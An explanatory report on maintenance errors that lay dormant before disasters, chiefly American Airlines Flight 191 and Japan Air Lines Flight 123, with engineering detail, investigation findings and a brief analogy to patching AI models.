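# Faulty repairs and maintenance errors that lay dormant before disaster

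## What a dormant maintenance error is

A dormant maintenance error is a mistake made during repair or maintenance that leaves the system working until it fails, which may be a day or decades later. Investigators have traced several of the worst aviation accidents and at least one major rail disaster to such errors. They are hard to guard against because the system works at first, and people tend to judge a repair by whether the system works afterwards.

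Many maintenance errors show up immediately. On 11 November 2018 an Embraer 190 of the Kazakh airline Air Astana took off from Alverca, near Lisbon, to fly home after a long scheduled overhaul by the Portuguese firm OGMA, whose technicians had installed the aileron cables wrongly in both wings. (Ailerons are the hinged panels on the back of the wings that roll an aircraft left or right.) FlightGlobal reported that the pilots had trouble controlling the jet almost immediately after take-off, and that at one point it rolled more than 90 degrees to the left while the yoke was turned hard to the right. *ERJ-190 Flying Control Rigging Error* (2019), by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how the crew debated ditching in the sea, regained some control and abandoned two approaches. They then landed on the runway next to the one they had aimed for, because the aircraft was drifting sideways.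 All six people aboard survived, but the flight had bent the airframe so badly that it was not worth repairing.

Repeated checks on the ground had missed that error, though the fault appeared quickly once the aircraft was in the air. During the overhaul the aircraft displayed a warning that a flight control fault made it unfit to dispatch. OGMA, with the manufacturer's help, spent 11 days looking for the cause without connecting it to the cables. The crew's own check of the controls before departure missed the error too. Portugal's accident investigators named the incorrect installation as the probable cause, and Halldale, an aviation training publisher, quotes them as also listing the design of the aileron system and the maintenance instructions among the contributing factors. OGMA has objected that the inquiry places too much of the responsibility on the maintenance firm.

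Boeing repaired a Japan Air Lines 747 in the summer of 1978 after its tail had struck a runway. The repair team joined part of the wall at the rear of the cabin with one row of rivets instead of two. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission estimated in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1987) that this cut the strength of that part of the joint to about 70 per cent. The aircraft then made 12,319 flights before the wall burst on 12 August 1985 and 520 people died.

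The difference comes from what each part must do on an ordinary flight, not from carelessness. An aileron has to move the right way from the moment the wheels leave the ground, so a reversed one is wrong on every flight, including the first. A joint with 70 per cent of its strength can still carry an ordinary flight's load, so the 747 could fly for a long time after losing its safety margin.

An *intervention* is any act of repair, servicing, alteration or update on a working system. *Latency* is the time, or the number of flights or uses, between the intervention and the failure. The two measures can differ widely. In 1990 a British Airways jet lost a windscreen about 27 hours after an engineer had fitted it, but on its first flight since the work. This counts as a dormant error here because the aircraft took off and climbed normally for 13 minutes, with no sign to the pilots that anything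 was wrong. One could argue, though, that it belongs with Air Astana and is not a dormant error.

### Why the system keeps working

An error can stay dormant because the damage takes time to grow. A crack or a worn thread may be harmless at first, but each flight makes it slightly worse. The Japan Air Lines joint failed this way, as did, in part, the engine mounting of American Airlines Flight 191. That plane, a DC-10, lost its left engine at Chicago in 1979, and the crash killed 271 people aboard and two on the ground. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the crash to a maintenance error "committed months earlier" (Guzzetti, in *The Deadliest Crash*).

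In other cases the damage doesn't grow, and the error needs a second event to trigger it. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the official inquiry report, describes a technician who rewired a London signal and left an old wire attached at one end and loose at the other. For two weeks the loose end touched nothing. Then the same technician changed a neighbouring relay (an electrical switch) and disturbed the wire, which touched its old terminal again. The next morning the signal failed to turn red behind a stationary train. The second event can also be a load, as it was for the British Airways windscreen. Most of its bolts were too thin, but they held until the aircraft had climbed high enough for the air inside the cabin to push the glass out.

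The fault may also be hidden from view. Once the work on the Japan Air Lines joint was finished, sealant covered its edge, and the Commission concluded that nobody could have seen by looking that the joint differed from the instructions. On China Airlines Flight 611, which broke up in 2002, a metal patch covered the scratched skin it was meant to make safe.

One accident can combine these. The Japan Air Lines cracks were growing while the sealant hid their cause. On Flight 191, the crack grew over some weeks, but the engine came off when the pilots raised the nose for take-off and the load on the mounting changed, according to the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA*.

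Inspectors can find growing damage before it causes a failure if they look in the right place often enough. They have almost no such chance with a loose wire, because its condition is much the same on the last safe day as on the first. The best chance of catching that kind of error is when the work is done, through a second person's check or a test that applies the real load. Covering a fault makes any inspection less useful, even by competent people who are trying to find it.

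### Pressure, rivets and fatigue

Most of the aircraft cases depend on a small amount of engineering.

Air at cruising height is too thin to breathe comfortably, so airliners pressurise the cabin. The BAC One-Eleven, the type that lost its windscreen, could fly at 35,000 feet with cabin air as dense as the air outside at about 8,000. The fuselage is therefore a pressure vessel. When the Japan Air Lines 747 reached about 24,000 feet on its last flight, the pressure inside was 8.66 pounds per square inch higher than outside, equivalent to roughly six tonnes on every square metre. The skin stretches under that load and relaxes again on the way down. One flight, with one pressurisation and one depressurisation, is a *flight cycle*. The aft pressure bulkhead, a dome of thin sheet metal at the back of the cabin, separates the cabin from the unpressurised tail and bears the same pressure difference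 on every flight.

Fuselage skins and bulkheads consist of many sheets riveted together. Load passes from one sheet to the next through the rivets, with the first sheet pulling on the rivet and the rivet pulling on the second sheet. When there are two rows of rivets, each carries part of the load. If one row is missing, the other must carry the full load, which raises the stress around each remaining hole, and stress is already highest at the edge of a hole.

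A *splice plate* is a metal strip that joins two sheets and carries load between them through rivets. A *doubler* is a metal patch riveted over damaged skin to carry load around the damage. The terms are sometimes mixed. In *B741, en-route, Gunma Japan 1985*, SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, uses "doubler plate" for the part that the Japanese investigators call a splice plate. According to SKYbrary, Boeing's procedure called for one *continuous* plate. Load cannot cross a gap in a plate, so a plate in two pieces may look much like a continuous one but carry much less load.

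Fatigue can break a weak joint. A load that metal could carry once without harm can crack it if repeated often enough. The crack usually starts where stress is high, such as the edge of a rivet hole, and each cycle lengthens it by a tiny amount. The cycles leave traces on the broken surface that are visible under an electron microscope, so investigators can estimate how many loads it took. The Japanese investigators estimated on the order of 10,000, close to the 12,319 flights since the repair. They estimated that the cracks began almost as soon as the aircraft returned to service and ran from about half of the rivet holes, reaching a total length of about 280 millimetres just before the accident. The final break is sudden because the remaining metal carries the whole load until it no longer can. Fatigue also depends more on the number of flights than on years in service. That 747 averaged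 nearly five flights a day, and the same joint on a long-haul aircraft might have lasted a good deal longer.

### Checks and signatures

Airlines inspect their aircraft for faults on a schedule. Light checks, known as A checks, are frequent; Japan Air Lines did them about every 250 flying hours on its short-range 747s. C checks are much heavier, and the airline did them about every 3,000 hours on the same aircraft. D checks are the heaviest and happen years apart. During a D check, mechanics strip out panels and linings to reach structure that is normally out of view. The names and intervals vary between airlines and aircraft types, and operators combine checks. The Air Astana overhaul, for example, combined a C check with work due every six years.

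The inspection schedule for the Japan Air Lines 747 relied on the bulkhead having been repaired properly. The aircraft went through six more C checks after the repair, and all of them included a general visual inspection of the back of the bulkhead, but none of the work cards singled out the joint. The Commission thought this reasonable for a bulkhead that the manufacturer had built and repaired properly, since the design left ample strength there and no other aircraft of the type had shown dangerous cracks in that place.

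An aircraft goes back into service when an authorised person signs a release certificate. *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how this worked in Britain in 1990. An engineer could not sign with only a basic licence and needed a rating for the aircraft type or an authorisation from an approved company such as British Airways. With either, an engineer could do most jobs within his trade and sign for them without supervision or an *independent inspection*, which is a check of finished work by a competent person who did not do it. Only the flying controls on the One-Eleven needed a duplicate inspection, so the manager who fitted the windscreen was the only person responsible for the quality of that job.

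More sign-offs help, but perhaps less than hoped. Boeing's inspector, the airline's staff and Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau all had some part in checking the faulty 1978 bulkhead repair. At OGMA, the technicians were properly certified, but the error still got past several safeguards, which investigators attributed partly to departures from the firm's own procedures.

### The main cases

The table gives the latency of each case, counted from the faulty work to the accident.

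| Accident | Intervention | Failure | Latency | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways 5390 | 9 June 1990: windscreen fitted with the wrong bolts | 10 June 1990 | About 27 hours (first flight) | 0 |
| Clapham Junction | 27 November 1988: old signal wire left connected | 12 December 1988 | 15 days | 35 |
| American Airlines 191 | Late March 1979: engine mounting cracked during refitting | 25 May 1979 | About eight weeks | 273 |
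| Japan Air Lines 123 | Summer 1978: bulkhead joint short of one rivet row | 12 August 1985 | Seven years (12,319 flights) | 520 |
| China Airlines 611 | May 1980: doubler fitted over a damaged tail | 25 May 2002 | 22 years | 225 |
| Alaska Airlines 261 | No single faulty act: a screw thread in the tail wore out for want of grease | 31 January 2000 | No starting date | 88 |

Unlike the other cases, Alaska 261 has no single job from which to measure the dormant period, because its maintenance failed through long intervals and poor lubrication.

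The latencies need careful interpretation even where there is such a job. Clapham Junction's is 15 days because the count starts with the bad wiring. It would be less than one day if the count started with the relay change that moved the wire, and the wire might have stayed where it was for years if nobody had worked on that shelf. The latency therefore depended more on the date of an unrelated job than on how bad the wiring was. For a fatigue crack, the latency is informative because the joint, the load and the number of flights largely determine it.

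This report covers only errors that ended in an accident, but some dormant errors never cause one. The windscreen that British Airways replaced in 1990 had stayed in place for four years, although most of its bolts were a tenth of an inch too short. It is hard to say how many aircraft are flying with such errors at any time, because the errors that a later check happens to remove leave little record.

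People now also draw the comparison with repairs to AI models. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an AI model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A *patch* is a targeted change to a deployed AI model, or to the software that runs it, meant to correct a fault. In both cases somebody alters a working system to change one thing, confirms that it changed, and puts the system back into use without being able to examine the rest in full. A side effect may go unnoticed until a user types something that nobody tried. The ideas of triggers and concealment apply fairly easily to AI models, but growth is more doubtful because a model's stored numbers do not wear with use.

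## Deciding whether and how to intervene: American Airlines Flight 191

Maintenance can cause failures as well as prevent them, so anyone planning an intervention has to ask whether the system would do better left alone. Some of the earliest figures on this come from the Second World War, when the biologist C. H. Waddington was one of the scientists advising RAF Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines. His group looked at how many repairs the command's bombers needed in the hours after each scheduled inspection. Ignizio's *The Waddington Effect, C4U Compliance and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* plots Waddington's data and shows repairs rising after an inspection, when an aircraft should have been most reliable, then settling at roughly six every ten hours at about the time the next inspection was due. Waddington concluded that inspection "tends to increase breakdowns" by disturbing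 machines that had been working tolerably well.

The figures can't separate mechanics' mistakes from new parts that failed early. They also cover only problems that appeared before the next inspection. An error that stays hidden for years, like the one in the Japan Air Lines bulkhead, would be counted as a successful job, so in that respect the Waddington effect probably understates the harm done by maintenance.

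United Airlines reached a similar view from its own records. In 1974, according to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the US Department of Defense commissioned the airline to describe how the industry planned its maintenance. Two United employees, Nowlan and Heap, did the work. Their report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), plotted the chance that a part that had survived so far would fail in its next stretch of service. They did this for many types of component, and the curves took six shapes. The US Navy later repeated the analysis on submarine equipment and found very different shares of components following each curve, in a study published as Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*.

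| How the failure rate changes with age | United Airlines | US Navy submarines |
|---|---|---|
| High at first, then steady, then rising as the part wears out | 4% | 2% |
| Steady, then rising as the part wears out | 2% | 10% |
| Rising gradually throughout | 5% | 17% |
| Low when new, rising quickly to a steady level | 7% | 9% |
| Steady throughout | 14% | 56% |
| High at first, then falling to a steady level | 68% | 6% |

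At United, only 11 per cent of component types wore out in a way that a fixed age limit (overhaul or replacement after a set number of hours) might have prevented. For 68 per cent, the failure rate was highest just after installation, so each overhaul returned the part to the period when it was most likely to fail. WBDG, an online guide for building designers, quotes the conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

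These percentages count types of component, not failures, and cover only the non-structural parts of airliners, though people often repeat them as laws of engineering. Metal structure does get weaker with repeated loading, so the 89 per cent doesn't apply to a fuselage joint. Airlines had also been replacing many parts on schedule, so few may have grown old enough to show wear. Age was measured from manufacture, overhaul or repair alike, so a high early failure rate could come from the factory or from the workshop. The results also seem to depend heavily on the equipment and its use. Among the Navy's submarine components, 29 per cent wore out with age, and only 6 per cent followed United's most common curve, perhaps because the Navy catches more early failures in trials before a boat goes to sea.

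A planning method called *reliability-centred maintenance* survived these doubts. Planners first consider what a failure would do. They look for a warning sign that mechanics can find in time, and replace parts by age only where there is evidence that they wear out. If no scheduled job would help, they leave the part alone, or redesign it if its failure would be dangerous.

### A job worth doing, and a quicker way to do it

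The work that led to the Flight 191 crash would probably have passed that test. The DC-10's wing engines hung from *pylons*, struts attached to the wing through ball-shaped bearings. Two bearings were at the front of each pylon, and a third was on the aft bulkhead, a metal frame at the back. The aft bearing was also at issue when a related UPS aircraft lost an engine in 2025. The DC-10's bearings had caused problems in service, and McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, issued bulletins in May 1975 and February 1978 offering better ones. Each airline could decide whether to fit them.

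The NTSB's *Loss of engine and stall on takeoff* (1979) gives the fullest account of what happened next. McDonnell Douglas recommended replacing the aft bearing when the engine was already off for another reason, and the procedure in its manual was to remove the engine first and then the pylon. American Airlines found it impractical to wait for an engine removal because it couldn't predict when an engine would need changing. It planned the work for C checks at its Tulsa base, when the engines would otherwise have stayed on the wing, and looked for a way to lower the engine and pylon together on a large forklift.

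American Airlines expected to save about 200 hours of labour per aircraft by using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit. The method would also cut the number of pipes, cables and wires to disconnect from 79 to 27, which the NTSB considered more important for safety. The argument was reasonable, since a mechanic can make a mistake refitting any connection. United was already lowering the engine and pylon together, though with an overhead hoist.

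American consulted the manufacturer, but the two sides remembered the conversation differently. A McDonnell Douglas field representative testified to telling the airline that the company "would not encourage this procedure", because of the risk in reattaching the combined engine and pylon to the wing. American's production manager recalled a concern about clearances, and assumed it referred to a different gap. McDonnell Douglas had no authority to forbid the method. In April 1977 it sent American the centre of gravity of the combined unit, which the airline needed to position the forklift.

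That year American tried the method in Los Angeles on four DC-10s belonging to a foreign airline. On the first, the mechanics struggled to undo the front fittings, so they removed the back bolt first and found the rest easier. They used the same reversed order on the other three, and none of the four aircraft was damaged. But these were DC-10-30s, which have more room around the aft fitting than the DC-10-10s in American's own fleet. The engineers had watched the first two units being lowered and raised but not unbolted, and nobody formally told them that the order had changed. In July 1978 American issued written instructions for its DC-10-10s with the fittings in the original order. The instructions included no warning that the order mattered, so the mechanics read them as a list of jobs to sign off in any sequence.

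### How the flange cracked

With the aft bolt out and the front fittings still attached, the engine and pylon could pivot about the front fittings. If the forklift's forks sank a little, the engine went down and the back of the pylon went up. The aft bulkhead had a *flange*, a flat lip of metal, along its top, and just above that was the *clevis*, the forked bracket under the wing that held the bearing. The gap between the clevis and the fastener heads on top of the flange was perhaps 0.045 inches (about a millimetre) at most and could be as small as 0.005 inches.

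The manufacturer's order of work, which took the engine off before the pylon, was much safer because it left far less weight hanging. Engine and pylon together weighed 13,477 pounds, with a center of gravity about 9 feet ahead of the front fittings. The aft bulkhead was about 6 feet behind those fittings. If the forks stopped carrying the weight, the flange would press against the clevis with a force of 13,477 × 9 ÷ 6, or just over 20,000 pounds. In American's tests after the crash, the flange began to crack at 6,400 pounds. The pylon alone weighed 1,865 pounds and its center of gravity was 3 feet ahead of the fittings, which gives a force of about 900 pounds. With the engine off, the hanging weight was far too small to break the flange, even if the operator made a mistake.

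The forklift wasn't precise enough for the combined unit. McDonnell Douglas tested the same model and found that an experienced operator could move the load in steps of roughly 0.2 inches, several times the largest gap. No mark showed the midpoint between the forks, so operators lined them up by eye. The forks could also sink by themselves. American's maintenance log has an April 1979 entry about forks "creeping down under load", and in June the forks dropped an inch in 30 minutes during a test because of a faulty valve. The NTSB calculated that a drop of 0.4 inches or less at the balance point could open a seven-inch crack. At the rate measured in June, the forks would drop 0.4 inches in about 12 minutes.

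American worked on the aircraft that became Flight 191 from 29 to 31 March 1979. The night shift removed the aft bolt before going off duty. Two day-shift mechanics then saw the top of the aft bulkhead resting against the bolts above the clevis, a position it could have reached only if the flange had already bent far enough to crack. The forklift had also run out of fuel at some point. The day shift couldn't remove the front fittings, found that the engine stand was out of line, and moved it about 12 inches before finishing the job. None of them realised that the flange had broken. The instructions required the inspector to check the connections and look for leaks after refitting, but not to check the flange or the fittings.

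The crack was about 10 inches long, and its surface had a crescent-shaped dent that matched the clevis. The longest crack on other aircraft was six inches, about what a single contact produced in tests. To explain the extra length, the NTSB considered whether shims, thin packing strips the factory had put on this flange, had stiffened it, and whether the clevis had struck it more than once. American suggested that engine thrust had lengthened a shorter crack on a later take-off. The investigators could not settle the question.

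### Eight weeks of flying, then 31 seconds

For eight weeks the aircraft flew normally. The highest stress that McDonnell Douglas measured on an undamaged bulkhead in flight was less than a tenth of what the metal could stand, so even a badly cracked one had strength to spare. Fatigue lengthened the crack by about three inches, mostly hidden under other parts. The airline's routine inspections were unlikely to find it. Because the flange carried little load, planners had put it in a sampling programme, in which mechanics inspected only a fraction of the fleet at long intervals. That made sense for a part that might slowly weaken with use, but the programme was never meant to find damage that mechanics had caused.

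On 25 May the flange gave way as the aircraft took off from Chicago for Los Angeles. The left engine and pylon swung up over the wing and fell on the runway, taking about three feet of the wing's front edge with them. The aircraft was already moving too fast to stop. Losing an engine shouldn't have been fatal, because the DC-10 could climb on the other two and its pilots had a procedure for doing so.

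As the pylon tore loose, however, it cut hydraulic lines inside the front of the wing. These lines moved the *slats*, panels that slide forward from the wing to give more lift at low speed. On the DC-10, only trapped hydraulic fluid held the slats out. When the fluid escaped, the air pushed the left wing's outer slats back in. This raised that wing's stall speed, below which it would lose much of its lift, from 124 to 159 knots.

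The pilots could not have known this. They couldn't see the wing from the cockpit, and the missing engine's generator had powered the captain's instruments, the stall warning and the slat disagreement light. The first officer followed the airline's procedure for an engine failure, which called for a climb at 153 knots. The aircraft reached 172 knots, then slowed as he followed the guidance on his instruments. At 159 knots, about 20 seconds after leaving the ground, the left wing stalled. The aircraft rolled past the vertical and hit the ground 11 seconds later.

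Thirteen pilots flew about 70 simulations of the take-off for investigators. Every pilot who copied the crew's control movements lost control. Many who lowered the nose as soon as the roll began were able to recover, but they knew what had happened to Flight 191. All of them agreed that the real crew could not reasonably have been expected to do the same, and the NTSB accepted this.

### Cracks on other aircraft

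After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered inspections of the whole DC-10 fleet. Inspectors found cracked flanges on six more aircraft, four at American and two at Continental Airlines. Fatigue had just begun to lengthen the crack on one of American's aircraft. Continental had also cracked and repaired the flanges of two other aircraft before the accident, which brought the total to nine, including the crashed aircraft.

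| How US airlines removed and refitted engine and pylon | Jobs | Cracked flanges |
|---|---|---|
| Engine first, then pylon | 87 | 0 |
| Together, on an overhead crane | 12 | 0 |
| Together, on a forklift | 76 | 9 |

The forklift method therefore caused damage about once in every eight jobs. The crane method caused no cracks in 12 jobs, but that doesn't show it was safe. Even at the forklift's rate of damage, there would be about a one-in-five chance of that result. The 87 jobs done in the manufacturer's order are much stronger evidence of safety. All the cracks were on DC-10-10s, the version with the tighter fit.

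Continental's two repairs came early enough to have warned American. On 19 December 1978, mechanics there removed a pin from the aft fitting, the back of the pylon moved up slightly, and they heard a bang like a pistol shot. On 22 February 1979, a forklift operator lowered the front of an engine when the lead mechanic had asked for it to be raised, and the flange on a second aircraft broke in the same way. Continental attributed both breaks to personal error, repaired the flanges by a method McDonnell Douglas had approved, and carried on. The regulations did not require it to tell the FAA.

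In January 1979 McDonnell Douglas told other DC-10 operators about the December damage in a short paragraph of a circular that also covered a lightning strike, a collapsed passenger stand and an injury in a galley lift. The paragraph described the broken flange but not the method that had broken it. American was on the mailing list, but the people responsible for its pylon work never saw it. Five weeks after Continental's second crack, American's mechanics began work on the aircraft that crashed.

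### Maintenance, design or oversight

The NTSB traced the accident to improper maintenance procedures. It concluded that American's engineers had adopted the forklift method without properly evaluating the procedure or the machine. They had discussed safety informally but never analyzed how a mistake or a mechanical fault might affect the structure. The engineer who wrote the instructions knew that the forklift could apply large forces but trusted the operators to control it within very small fractions of an inch.

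The investigators also blamed the design. They argued that McDonnell Douglas should have expected airlines to remove pylons, and should have made the flange strong enough to survive a knock or left enough space to avoid one. Seven pylons in the fleet had no gap between the fasteners and the clevis. In the manufacturer's defence, the pylon met the rules in force when the DC-10 was certified, and mechanics had removed many pylons without harm. McDonnell Douglas maintained that designers need consider only the accidental damage that routine servicing might cause.

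McDonnell Douglas had a weaker case on the slats. Some other airliners had mechanical locks to keep them extended. The company had calculated that an engine failure together with a slat failure on take-off was extremely improbable, and the regulator had accepted the design. But the calculation left out the loss of a whole pylon, which caused both failures at once. The company had treated this like the loss of a wing, which nobody analyses because the aircraft can't fly afterwards. The NTSB rejected the comparison because pylons had failed before and an aircraft without one could still fly.

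The FAA was mostly uninvolved. Its Tulsa office had asked American to send only the cover sheets of its engineering orders. The cover sheet for this one classed the work as minor, so the inspector saw no reason to spend staff time on it. He learned about the forklift method five days after the crash. The NTSB listed poor surveillance and reporting among the contributing causes, though it accepted that the regulator couldn't watch everything. The full document probably wouldn't have alarmed him, since it listed the fittings in the original order and American's own engineers had seen no danger in it. A report from Continental explaining how the flanges broke would have been far more useful.

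These explanations are compatible because they address different steps in the same sequence of events. The forklift method accounts for the crack, and the tight fit helps explain why a small slip was enough to cause it. Without the weaknesses in the slats and warning systems, the crew would probably have faced an engine failure rather than a crash.

### Questions before the first use

American was entitled to change the approved procedure without outside permission, so its own internal review was the main safeguard. That review needed to start by identifying what the old procedure protected. A few minutes' calculation with the weights and distances shows that leaving the engine attached to the pylon raised the possible load on the flange from about 900 pounds to more than 20,000.

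The reviewers also had to ask what would happen if the equipment failed or its operator made a mistake, and to quantify the risk. They needed to know how far the forks could move by accident, how much clearance there was, and what would happen if the fuel ran out or a shift ended halfway through the job. A forklift that moves in steps of 0.2 inches should not be used near a gap of 0.045 inches unless something else holds the load.

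A trial of a maintenance procedure should use the same version of the aircraft, and the engineers should watch all of it, particularly the awkward steps. The lack of damage to four DC-10-30s was weak evidence that the procedure was safe for the DC-10-10. The instructions should also specify which steps must happen in order. Mechanics who can't follow that order should stop and tell the engineers, because nobody has reviewed the procedure in any other order.

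Someone should call the other airlines that do the same job and ask what damage they have caused, including any they blamed on a careless mechanic. The review also has to assume that damage will happen anyway and decide who will look for it. At Tulsa, that would have meant inspecting the flange closely before the aircraft left the hangar, when it probably already had a crack up to 10 inches long.

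## Carrying out a structural repair: Japan Air Lines Flight 123

The Japan Air Lines repair went wrong at a later stage than the American Airlines job, for which engineers chose a dangerous method before any work began. Boeing, which had built the 747, planned the repair sensibly, and when a problem turned up halfway through, one of its engineers specified a sound correction. The people working on the bulkhead then fitted something slightly different and left no written record of it.

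### The tail strike

On 2 June 1978, the 747 scraped its rear fuselage along the runway while landing at Osaka on a flight from Tokyo. The accident seriously injured two passengers and slightly injured 23 others. The impact bent or cracked many of the frames in the tail and deformed the lower part of the aft pressure bulkhead. Japan Air Lines hired Boeing to do the repair and flew the aircraft to Tokyo after some temporary work.

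The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission put the aircraft's flying time at the time of the repair at 8,832 hours, which corresponds to about 6,500 flights. The FAA's *Boeing 747-SR100*, a study of the accident, gives 16,200 hours and 12,300 flights for the same date, but those are the totals for the seven years after the repair. Subtracting the FAA's figure from the lifetime total of 18,835 flights would wrongly suggest that the joint lasted about 6,500 flights, roughly half the true number.

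Boeing sent more than 40 people, including engineers and inspectors, who worked in the airline's hangar from 17 June to 11 July. The plan was to replace the major damaged parts with the parts Boeing used on new aircraft and to join them the way the factory did. For the bulkhead, that meant replacing the lower half.

The bulkhead is a dome about 4.6 metres across, made of 18 fan-shaped aluminium sheets, each less than a millimetre thick. Stiffeners run outwards from the centre like spokes, and four circular straps cross them. An area of sheet enclosed by stiffeners and straps is called a *bay*. The faulty joint ran from the rim towards the centre on the left side, where the old upper half met the new lower half.

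### One plate becomes two pieces

The team attached the new half at its rim, then drilled rivet holes along its top edge to match the holes already in the upper half. Boeing's inspector found that the holes along almost all of the left-hand joint were too close to the edge of the new sheet. A rivet can tear through the strip of metal between its hole and the edge if that strip is too narrow.

The Commission suggested that the parts may have fit poorly because the old holes were out of line, the new sheet was too short, or the thin halves had warped. It also suggested that the fuselage may have bent in the tail strike, or sagged when the team cut part of it away. The team held up the tail with extra jacks and kept the load on each at a set value, but nobody measured whether the fuselage had changed shape. The sheet in the finished bulkhead had also buckled slightly in six places, which may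 be another sign that the parts did not fit together freely.

A Boeing engineer told the team to put a single splice plate between the two halves, running behind three rows of rivets. The top and middle rows were to go through the upper sheet, and the bottom row through the lower one. The upper sheet could then pass its load into the plate through two rows, and the plate could pass it on to the lower sheet. The Commission considered this instruction essentially correct.

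On 26 June the team fitted a narrower plate that reached only the middle and bottom rows, and put a separate strip of filler behind the top row. They made both pieces from the old bulkhead. They also cut a strip about 20 millimetres wide from the edge of the lower sheet. The change affected two bays of the joint, a little over a metre, between the first and third straps.

| Rivet row | Joint as specified | Joint as fitted |
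|---|---|---|
| Top | Joins the upper sheet to the plate | Joins the upper sheet to a filler that stops short of the plate |
| Middle | Joins the upper sheet to the plate | Joins the upper sheet to the plate, alone |
| Bottom | Joins the plate to the lower sheet | Joins the plate to the lower sheet |

The top rivets were all in place but no longer helped to hold the two halves together, so the load had to cross through the middle row. The joint had three rows of rivets, and two of them were supposed to carry load from the upper sheet, which may be why the FAA mentions two rows in one passage and three in another.

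According to the FAA, the plate was hard to fit because it had to curve in two directions to match the dome, so the team cut it in two and fitted the pieces separately. The Commission's account describes what the team fitted but doesn't explain why. If the FAA is right, the change may have looked harmless, because the two pieces filled the same space as one plate and every hole had a rivet. The engineer who knew that the plate had to be continuous had no record of the cut.

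The Commission estimated that this part of the joint fell to about 70 per cent of its proper strength, a loss of about 30 per cent.

### Why every check passed it

Boeing's inspector examined the finished work on 27 June and did not notice that it differed from the instruction. The sheets and sealant hid the cut, so the best chance to catch the mistake was before the sheets covered the plate. The Commission judged that the management of the work, including inspection while it was in progress, was partly inadequate.

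The airline and Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau relied heavily on paperwork. Japan Air Lines read the work records, attended the system tests and confirmed that Boeing had done each item in the contract. The Bureau's engineers reviewed the drawings for the repair plan and, after the work had finished, checked the bulkhead joint from the records. None of these documents showed that the splice plate had been fitted in two pieces, so a careful reader would have approved the joint. The Commission considered these checking methods normal for the time.

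On 9 July the team pressurised the cabin to 4 pounds per square inch (psi) and measured how quickly the air leaked out. The leak rate was within limits. At typical cruising heights the pressure difference would be about 7.4 to 8.7 psi, so an ordinary flight loaded the joint about twice as heavily as the test did. Boeing's factory procedure had a further step at 12 psi, but the team left it out because the FAA did not require it.

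The 12 psi step might not have exposed the fault. The joint had 70 per cent of its strength left, so it would have broken at 12 psi only if a correct joint would have broken below about 17 psi. The designers had left a good margin there, so the faulty joint might well have passed. Passing a test at one high load would also have shown little about how the joint would hold up under thousands of smaller ones.

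The aircraft then made test flights on 10 and 11 July. On the first, the crew found a fault in the movement of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Before the second flight, mechanics replaced the screw that drives it. The bulkhead held its pressure on both flights, and the Bureau passed the aircraft on 12 July.

### Seven years of cracks

After the crash, investigators found fatigue in the bulkhead, spread very unevenly along the joint. The metal met the specifications for composition, hardness and strength, and they found no corrosion on the broken surfaces.

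| Bay, counting from the rim | Rows holding the upper sheet | Rivet holes with fatigue cracks | Metal between holes already cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | 6 of 28 | Under 1% |
| 2 | One | 21 of 25 | 56% |
| 3 | One | 10 of 25 | 14% |
| 4 | Two | 16 of 25 | 4% |
| 5 | Two | 4 of 23 | Under 1% |

Bays 2 and 3, where the team had fitted the two pieces, had about 94 per cent of the total crack length. Bay 2 was much worse than bay 3, which the single row of rivets doesn't explain. By the last flight, more than half the metal between bay 2's rivet holes had already cracked through.

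The Commission dated the cracks from *striations*, fine stripes on the broken surface. Each stripe marks roughly one flight, and the distance between stripes is how far the crack grew on that flight. At the 53rd rivet hole, the spacing was proportional to the distance from the centre of the hole raised to the power of 1.43, so the crack sped up as it grew. At 2.5 millimetres from the centre it grew about 0.36 thousandths of a millimetre per flight, and at 14 millimetres about 4.4 thousandths, or 12 times as fast.

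Adding up those steps gave 8,497 flights for that crack. The investigators did the same at 16 other places and got estimates from 3,246 to 13,615. Two of the 17 estimates exceeded the 12,319 flights the aircraft had made since the repair, so the method is only approximate. But most were within a few thousand flights of the overall estimate of 10,000, which is good evidence that the cracks dated from the repair.

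Japan Air Lines' cabin pressure setting slightly hastened the failure. Crews could limit the pressure difference to 6.9 psi on short, low flights, but the airline always left the switch at 8.9 psi. When it introduced this model, it had estimated that doing so would shorten the fuselage's fatigue life by about 6 per cent. For the faulty joint, a 6 per cent reduction amounts to fewer than 800 flights, or about five months of this aircraft's flying. The FAA also concluded that the lower setting would only have delayed the failure. It still considers the higher setting a maintenance failing, because the airline had based its structural inspection intervals on the lower pressure.

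### One bay at a time

Boeing had designed the bulkhead on the assumption that it might crack. The straps and stiffeners around each bay were supposed to contain any crack that started there. Engineers calculated that with one whole bay cracked, the bulkhead could still withstand 9.4 psi, the highest pressure the cabin's relief valves would allow. They expected someone to see the crack or notice escaping air before it went any further. This principle is known as *one-bay fail-safe*.

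The designers had also planned for a bay giving way in flight. Air would rush into the unpressurised tail, where a relief door would open to keep the pressure there below 1.5 psi.

The assumption failed at the repaired joint because cracks were growing from dozens of rivet holes in several bays at once. The cracks were small, followed the line of the rivets, and lay where the sheets overlapped, so they were hard to see and let out little air. If one bay failed, its neighbours were meant to take over the load, but they were cracking too. The Commission concluded that the bulkhead had probably lacked its fail-safe capability from the day of the repair.

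According to the FAA, tests after the accident showed that a crack could run right through the straps, and Boeing had not tested the straps well enough on a surface that curves in two directions. If so, the design had a weakness that even a perfect repair would not have removed. The cause of the crash remains the same, since the cracks started from the faulty joint, but the straps offered less protection against a spreading crack than people had believed.

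A crash in October 1971 had given warning of this kind of failure. The rear bulkhead of a British European Airways Vanguard burst over Belgium after corrosion had eaten through the metal under a bonded plate. The escaping air wrecked the tail, and all 63 people aboard died. Inspectors then found similar corrosion in eight more of the airline's Vanguards. The Commission accepted that the 747 met the rules in force when Boeing designed it, but thought nobody had given enough attention to preventing one failure in the tail from leading to the next.

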